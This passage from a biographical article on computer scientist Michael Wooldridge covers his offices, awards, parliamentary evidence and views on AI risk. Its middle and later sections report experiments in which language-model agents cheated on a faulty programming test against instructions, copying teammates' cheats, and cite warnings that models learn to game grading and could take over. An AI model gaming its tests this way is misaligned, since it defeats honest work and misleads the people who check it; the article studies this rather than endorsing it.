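During his first years as head of department, Wooldridge was also president of two of the main organisations in AI, EurAI from 2014 to 2016 and IJCAI from 2015 to 2017. EurAI brings together Europe's national AI societies and oversees the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence, whose programme he had chaired in Lisbon in 2010. IJCAI runs the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's oldest meetings. The president of each organisation leads its board, so the work is largely organisational.

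The IJCAI conference, held every second year since 1969, became annual in 2016. Boards plan such meetings well ahead, so the decision was probably made before Wooldridge's presidency.

In July 2015 he chaired the IJCAI conference in Buenos Aires. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, released an open letter there from AI and robotics researchers calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. IJCAI did not write the letter, and his role as chair does not mean that he signed it.

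In 2015, ACM made Wooldridge a fellow for his contributions to multi-agent systems and to the formal study of rational action in them. Academia Europaea elected him a member the same year.

### The Lovelace Medal and a forecast about assistants

Wooldridge shared the British Computer Society's (BCS) 2020 Lovelace Medal with Jennings and Ian Horrocks, another Oxford computer scientist. The society honoured Wooldridge and Jennings as founders of the multi-agent field, which had grown from tens of researchers to a worldwide community. Horrocks won for unrelated work on representing knowledge in logic, according to the University of Oxford's *BCS Lovelace Medal 2020*.

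Wilson calls the medal Britain's top award in computing in *AI pioneer recognised for outstanding contribution to computing*, an article from Jennings's employer, Imperial College London. Wilson also says the pair's 1995 survey is still the most cited paper in the area. The reasons given for the award mostly concern cooperation, coordination and negotiation between agents, and do not mention rational verification.

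Martin Cooper interviewed Wooldridge and Jennings for the society about the award. Wooldridge admitted that around 2000 he had begun to wonder whether the field was "barking up the wrong tree". He thought phone assistants had since proved his doubts wrong, and that they had taken so long to arrive because people had not had enough computing power in their pockets.

He was still confident that people's software assistants would deal with one another directly. He also expected driverless cars to communicate, and described schemes in which the cars would bid for time slots at a busy junction. People would remain accountable for what their software did, since nobody can delegate a legal obligation to a program.

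Programs with different owners were already dealing with one another in finance. In his ACM interview, also from 2020, Wooldridge cited high-frequency trading systems, which buy and sell without human intervention. He described the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated markets lost billions of dollars within minutes. Much of his research at the time concerned how to understand such events and when to intervene.

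By 2026 his forecast about assistants looks largely right, at least about what the technology can do. Most of the new agents run on large language models, AI models trained on very large amounts of text. In one experiment, a Stanford-led team had such agents negotiate over real products on behalf of buyers and sellers. Buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more, and sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14% of their profit, according to the Oxford Martin School's *AI agents could give everyone a lawyer, an accountant and a negotiator*.

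Agents also influence each other in ways that have little to do with bargaining. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was wrong and every correct program failed it, so they could pass only by cheating. Their instructions were not to tailor code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete.

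When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, but in teams 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats also cheated. Vaid also placed one agent that cheated persistently in networks of 256 agents, with no work marked as accepted. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the same networks moved to a second problem, no agents cheated.

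Most of these experiments used a single OpenAI model, and the results varied between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The agents were also teammates on a shared task, so the study does not test Wooldridge's forecast about assistants with different owners.

It does bear on rational verification, which takes each agent's preferences as given. An agent that sees a cheat accepted learns what the system will accept, and a rational agent might well use that information. This reasoning has a harder time explaining why a third of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that was almost always marked as rejected. Vaid suggests that the cheat also showed them how to pass the test. Either way, a designer who assumed that the agents simply wanted their work accepted would have predicted their behaviour badly.

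Researchers have only begun to apply formal verification to such agents. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) includes just two studies that verify multi-agent systems, and both treat the system as a single sequence of steps instead of agents acting at the same time. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports no earlier work that uses formal verification to check whether language-model agents follow the rules of a negotiation. Its proposed method checks individual messages during the negotiation, because checking every state the system could reach would take too long.

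## The Alan Turing Institute, Parliament and public views on AI risk, 2017 to 2026

Wooldridge joined the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, in 2018, while he was head of department at Oxford. By October 2020 he was its programme director for AI. One University of Oxford page lists him as co-programme director, so he may have shared the post for some of that time.

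In May 2022 the institute chose Wooldridge to lead an expanded programme of foundational AI research, according to Hertford College's *Mike Wooldridge to lead AI expansion at Alan Turing Institute* (2022). The programme was to support the government's National AI Strategy and add to the fundamental research already under way in other British groups, according to the University of Oxford's *Expansion of AI at the Alan Turing Institute*. The announcement named no specific projects. He kept his Oxford post.

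Wooldridge moved to an advisory role in early 2024, when the institute made him and Jon Crowcroft special advisers, according to Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute hits 'key milestone' in AI strategy*. The institute also appointed four new directors, including Andrew Duncan, who took charge of fundamental research. At the time it had three "grand challenges" (defence, the environment and health) alongside its general work on AI and data science.

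In October 2025 the institute launched a new programme focused on those three areas. Horton (2025) reports in *New Turing Programme Aims to Harness AI for National Priorities* that it had by then closed, spun out or completed 78 projects that did not fit. The change followed reports that the technology secretary had considered withdrawing the institute's £100 million of funding. The three areas do not include foundational AI, which Wooldridge had been brought in to expand.

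### A fellowship on market crashes

In 2021 Wooldridge also won a five-year Turing AI World-Leading Researcher Fellowship from UKRI, the government's research funding body. The fellowship is a research grant held at Oxford, separate from his institute post despite the similar name. UKRI awarded five of these fellowships, two of them to Oxford. Wooldridge's was worth £3,625,312, and the University of Oxford added at least £400,000. His industrial partners included JP Morgan, Accenture and Vodafone.

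In part of the work, Wooldridge uses agent-based models to study "flash crashes" like the one in May 2010. These models simulate a market by giving many artificial traders their own rules and letting them trade.

A toy example shows why this is useful. Suppose a share costs £100 and each block of shares sold lowers the price by £1. Ten trading programs hold one block each. The first sells if the price falls to £99, the second if it falls to £98, and so on down to £90. An outside investor sells one block. The price drops to £99, so the first program sells, which lowers the price to £98 and sets off the second. All ten end up selling, and the price falls to £89.

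If the triggers are instead £2 apart, at £99, £97, £95 and so on, the same investor's sale sets off only the first program, and the price stops at £98. In both cases each program does what its owner wanted, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the danger.

Unlike rational verification, a simulation can easily include traders who are not perfectly rational, but it only shows what happened in the runs somebody tried.

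### Evidence to the House of Lords

On 10 October 2017 Wooldridge gave evidence at the first session of the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. The other witnesses were Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who was co-chairing a government review of AI, and Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*. They disagreed less than one might expect, judging by the transcript in the committee's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume*.

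Wooldridge said that the real progress of the past decade had been in narrow AI. A program can learn a task such as recognising faces from huge numbers of examples of right and wrong answers. He described general AI as the dream of conscious, self-aware machines that could hold a conversation like the one in the committee room, and said it was possible but "not in sight".

This definition covers both conversation and consciousness. By 2023 millions of people were holding such conversations with ChatGPT, but that did not establish that it was conscious. Wooldridge's forecast therefore looks poor on conversation, while the part about consciousness remains hard to test.

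The sociologist Lord Giddens asked whether the obstacle was logical, since a machine that only manipulates symbols might never understand what they mean. Bostrom replied that in older programs the letter A could stand for "apple", but the computer could not recognise an apple. Newer systems, he said, learn from pictures what apples look like, and a robot could connect that knowledge to handling real ones.

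Bostrom thought it an open question how far AI would get with reasoning and common sense in the next ten years. His main long-term proposal was that Britain should start to commit itself to developing AI for the benefit of all humanity, not just one company or nation. He did not warn the committee about extinction. Hall concentrated on more immediate problems, including biased data, companies' responsibility for their algorithms, and the drivers who would lose their jobs to automated vehicles.

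Wooldridge opposed a general AI law. He preferred to look at particular areas, such as healthcare and insurance, and to ask what AI added to the data protection law Britain had had since 1984. For example, suppose Facebook could predict from someone's posts that they were developing dementia. The user never provided that information, so would the company have to tell them?

Bostrom agreed that a general law was unnecessary, and said his commitment to the common good was not something to legislate for the following year. Hall did not directly answer the question about a general law, but she wanted companies to be accountable for what they built and pointed to a Royal Society proposal for a body to oversee the use of data.

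Wooldridge wanted international action on autonomous weapons and compared it to the effort against landmines. He described a cheap drone carrying explosives, a camera and a small computer, which would fly around London and attack the first person it recognised. He said a good master's student could already build the software.

Some newspapers presented his evidence as uncritical enthusiasm for AI. Wooldridge objected to this in *Mike Wooldridge speaks on AI at The House of Lords* and listed unemployment, privacy and autonomous weapons as his main concerns. He also expressed his doubts about conscious machines more strongly than he had to the committee, writing that he saw no path to them.

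The government later took a similar position on legislation. In early 2024 it declined to introduce AI-specific regulation for the time being and gave existing regulators more money, although it accepted that every country would eventually need to legislate.

### Returning to the predictions

Wooldridge and Hall returned to the Lords on 14 October 2020, where Wooldridge said he stood by his 2017 predictions. He had not entirely kept to his view of driverless cars, however. In 2017 he had called the technology "solved" and said the cars could plausibly be on motorways within five years. In his ACM interview, published eight days before the 2020 session, he said that cars able to drive anywhere without human help were "still a way off", because they lacked the common sense to deal with the many rare situations that nobody could anticipate.

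He was more careful about jobs. In the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2020), he recalled that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had suggested in 2016 that hospitals might as well stop training radiologists. Wooldridge doubted that a single radiologist had lost a job to AI since then. Reading X-rays is only part of a radiologist's job, and he expected AI to make them better at it. He was much less hopeful about call centres, where staff mostly follow a script.

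Besides the misuse of personal data, the risk that concerned him most in 2020 was complacency. People see a system make good decisions and start to rely on it, even though it may fail badly on an unusual case. One of his examples was a system in Durham for judging whether the police should keep someone in custody overnight. He wanted such systems to be "another voice in the room", with a person still making the decision.

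In 2023 the Lords Communications and Digital Committee appointed Wooldridge specialist adviser for its inquiry into large language models. The committee examined what Britain needed to do over the next one to three years, according to the UK Parliament's *Large language models*. Witnesses included Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, several regulators and the government's chief scientific adviser.

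Wooldridge advised the committee on subjects including copyright and the difference between open and closed models. The committee's report was optimistic about the technology but called for quick, proportionate action to reduce its risks, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor of Computer Science assists House of Lords committee as specialist advisor*. A committee's members decide its conclusions, so the report is weak evidence of its adviser's own opinions. The report also covers only a short period ahead, and many people who worry about existential risk from AI, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, have longer periods in mind. This limits what the report can settle about that risk.

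### Takeover and present harms

Wooldridge has made his own case mainly to the public. He wrote a short Ladybird guide to AI in 2018 and *The Road to Conscious Machines*, a history of the field for general readers, in 2020. He argues in the second book that conscious machines remain a remote possibility, and that fear of a robot takeover distracts people from more immediate harms such as biased algorithms and fake news. He gave ACM the further example of employers using AI to monitor and direct everything a worker does. He also worried that exaggerated hopes would damage the field, as they had before.

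In December 2023 he presented the Royal Institution Christmas Lectures, a series for children that Michael Faraday began in the nineteenth century and the BBC now broadcasts. His three lectures, "The Truth about AI", explained machine learning through demonstrations with audience members, according to AIhub's *The Truth about AI* (2024).

In a chapter title in his 2020 book, Wooldridge calls the singularity "bullshit". The singularity is the idea that machines will become as intelligent as people and then keep making themselves more intelligent until nobody can control them. When Bi (2025) asked him about the title in *Transcript for Interview with Michael Wooldridge*, he called the idea "deeply implausible" and complained that it dominates any serious discussion of AI's risks. He thought the debate had become slightly hysterical after the release of ChatGPT but had since calmed down.

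He also gave a fair summary of the opposing argument, that even an unlikely event deserves attention if it would be bad enough. If there were a one in a thousand chance that AI would kill eight billion people, the expected loss would be eight million lives, more than enough to justify a large research effort. At one in a billion, it would be eight lives. The strength of this argument depends on the probability, and "deeply implausible" could describe either figure.

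Wooldridge suggested that the idea spreads because it resembles *Frankenstein* and parents' nightmare of a child who turns on them. He may be right about its appeal, but the idea could still be correct even if people believe it for bad reasons. A system could be dangerous without being conscious, because it could be hard to stop if it pursued the wrong goal competently enough.

His 2017 argument that progress had been confined to narrow tasks has also weakened. The abstract for his own 2026 lecture describes systems that appear able to take on any task.

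Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, was much more alarmed. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026). He worries that training rewards models for getting high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. According to the same report, Hinton told the audience that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to control it.

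Hinton's forecast about radiologists is a reason to be cautious about predicted dates. But Wooldridge spoke to Bi twenty months before Christiano's warning, and AI changed a lot in between. Christiano also describes a specific way things could go wrong, and pointing to past hype in general does not address it. Vaid's experiments, in which agents cheated to pass a faulty test, show the same kind of behaviour on a small scale, but not that it would lead to a takeover.

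Agents that game their tests make it harder to separate present harms from future ones. They are already a problem for anyone who uses their code, and learning how to prevent the gaming might also reduce the danger that concerns Christiano. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who has worked on both kinds of risk, told Obsolete that the choice between AI ethics and AI safety is a false one.

Wooldridge's complaint about distraction is still reasonable where time is short, as in a parliamentary hearing or a news programme. But the 2017 Lords session is slight evidence against it, because the committee spent most of its time on jobs, data and education even though one of the best-known writers on superintelligence was in the room.

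### "This is not the AI we were promised"

On 18 February 2026 Wooldridge gave the Royal Society's Faraday Prize Lecture, "This is not the AI we were promised". For decades people had expected AI to be remorselessly logical, but the AI that arrived was very different. In the abstract (Royal Society, *Michael Faraday Prize Lecture*, 2026), he says that systems like ChatGPT have remarkable abilities but cannot tell what is true, do not know their own limits, contradict themselves and are "comically suggestible".

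Wooldridge had spent much of his career on logic-based AI. In the lecture he argued that language models fall short in this area because they are bad at revising their beliefs coherently when they learn something new. For example, if a scheduling assistant learns that Tuesday's meeting is cancelled, it should also drop its beliefs that its owner is busy then and that she needs the room. If it still believes she is busy, it will decline an invitation for that time even though she is free.

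Wooldridge contrasted language models, which work mainly by matching patterns in vast amounts of data, with what he called "algorithmic intelligence", in which a computer works out a precise and reliable answer to a well-defined problem. He argued that current AI does not work the second way (Hertford College, *Professor Michael Wooldridge delivers Faraday Prize Lecture at Royal Society*, 2026).

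Eight months later this contrast looked much less sharp. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released on 6 October. The result implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, which computer scientists take to mean that no fast method can do this. Aaronson also reported OpenAI's proof that randomness adds no power to computations that use very little memory.

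The first proof has a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that each step follows from the ones before. Lean is a good example of algorithmic intelligence in Wooldridge's sense, since it rejects a faulty step however persuasive it looks. The AI did not need to be reliable at every attempt, because Lean would catch its mistakes, but it still had to find a long, correct argument, which a checker cannot do. According to Aaronson, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction. So "pattern matching", whatever it means, evidently does not rule out original and exact mathematics.

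So AI can now produce precise, reliable answers to some very hard, well-defined problems, at least when it works with a checker. The proofs don't affect Wooldridge's other claims, which concern situations with no checker. Lean cannot check whether a chatbot's account of a historical event is true, or whether the chatbot will give a different answer when someone rephrases the question. The proofs are also no evidence that a model can detect when a question in ordinary conversation is beyond its ability. Vaid's results support Wooldridge on suggestibility, since some agents copied even cheats they had seen rejected.

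People are inconsistent and suggestible too, which is a good reason to doubt that inconsistency proves a system has no mind. But that doesn't help someone decide whether to trust the system with her diary.

Wooldridge also said that current systems are disembodied, with no awareness of time or the state of the world. This seems truer of a chatbot alone than of AI in general, given Bostrom's point about robots in 2017. The mathematical proofs have no bearing on his claim.

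These weaknesses don't make AI safe, because an inconsistent system can still do damage if people give it enough control. Wooldridge told the Lords something similar about complacency in 2020. He ended the lecture by calling the safe and effective use of these systems one of the foremost technological challenges of the time.

### Books, offices and honours since 2021

Wooldridge returned to game theory in May 2026 with *Life Lessons from Game Theory*, written for general readers. By 2024 he was also co-editor-in-chief of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, and he was general chair of that year's AAAI conference in Vancouver.

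Wooldridge won the AAAI/EAAI Patrick Henry Winston Outstanding Educator Award in 2021 and EurAI's Distinguished Service Award in 2023. In 2025 he won the Royal Society's Michael Faraday Prize for communicating science to the public. He was the first computer scientist to receive it in its 40-year history, according to the University of Oxford's *Michael Wooldridge Receives Faraday Prize from Royal Society*.

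The Royal Academy of Engineering elected him a fellow in 2025, and the Royal Society did the same in 2026.
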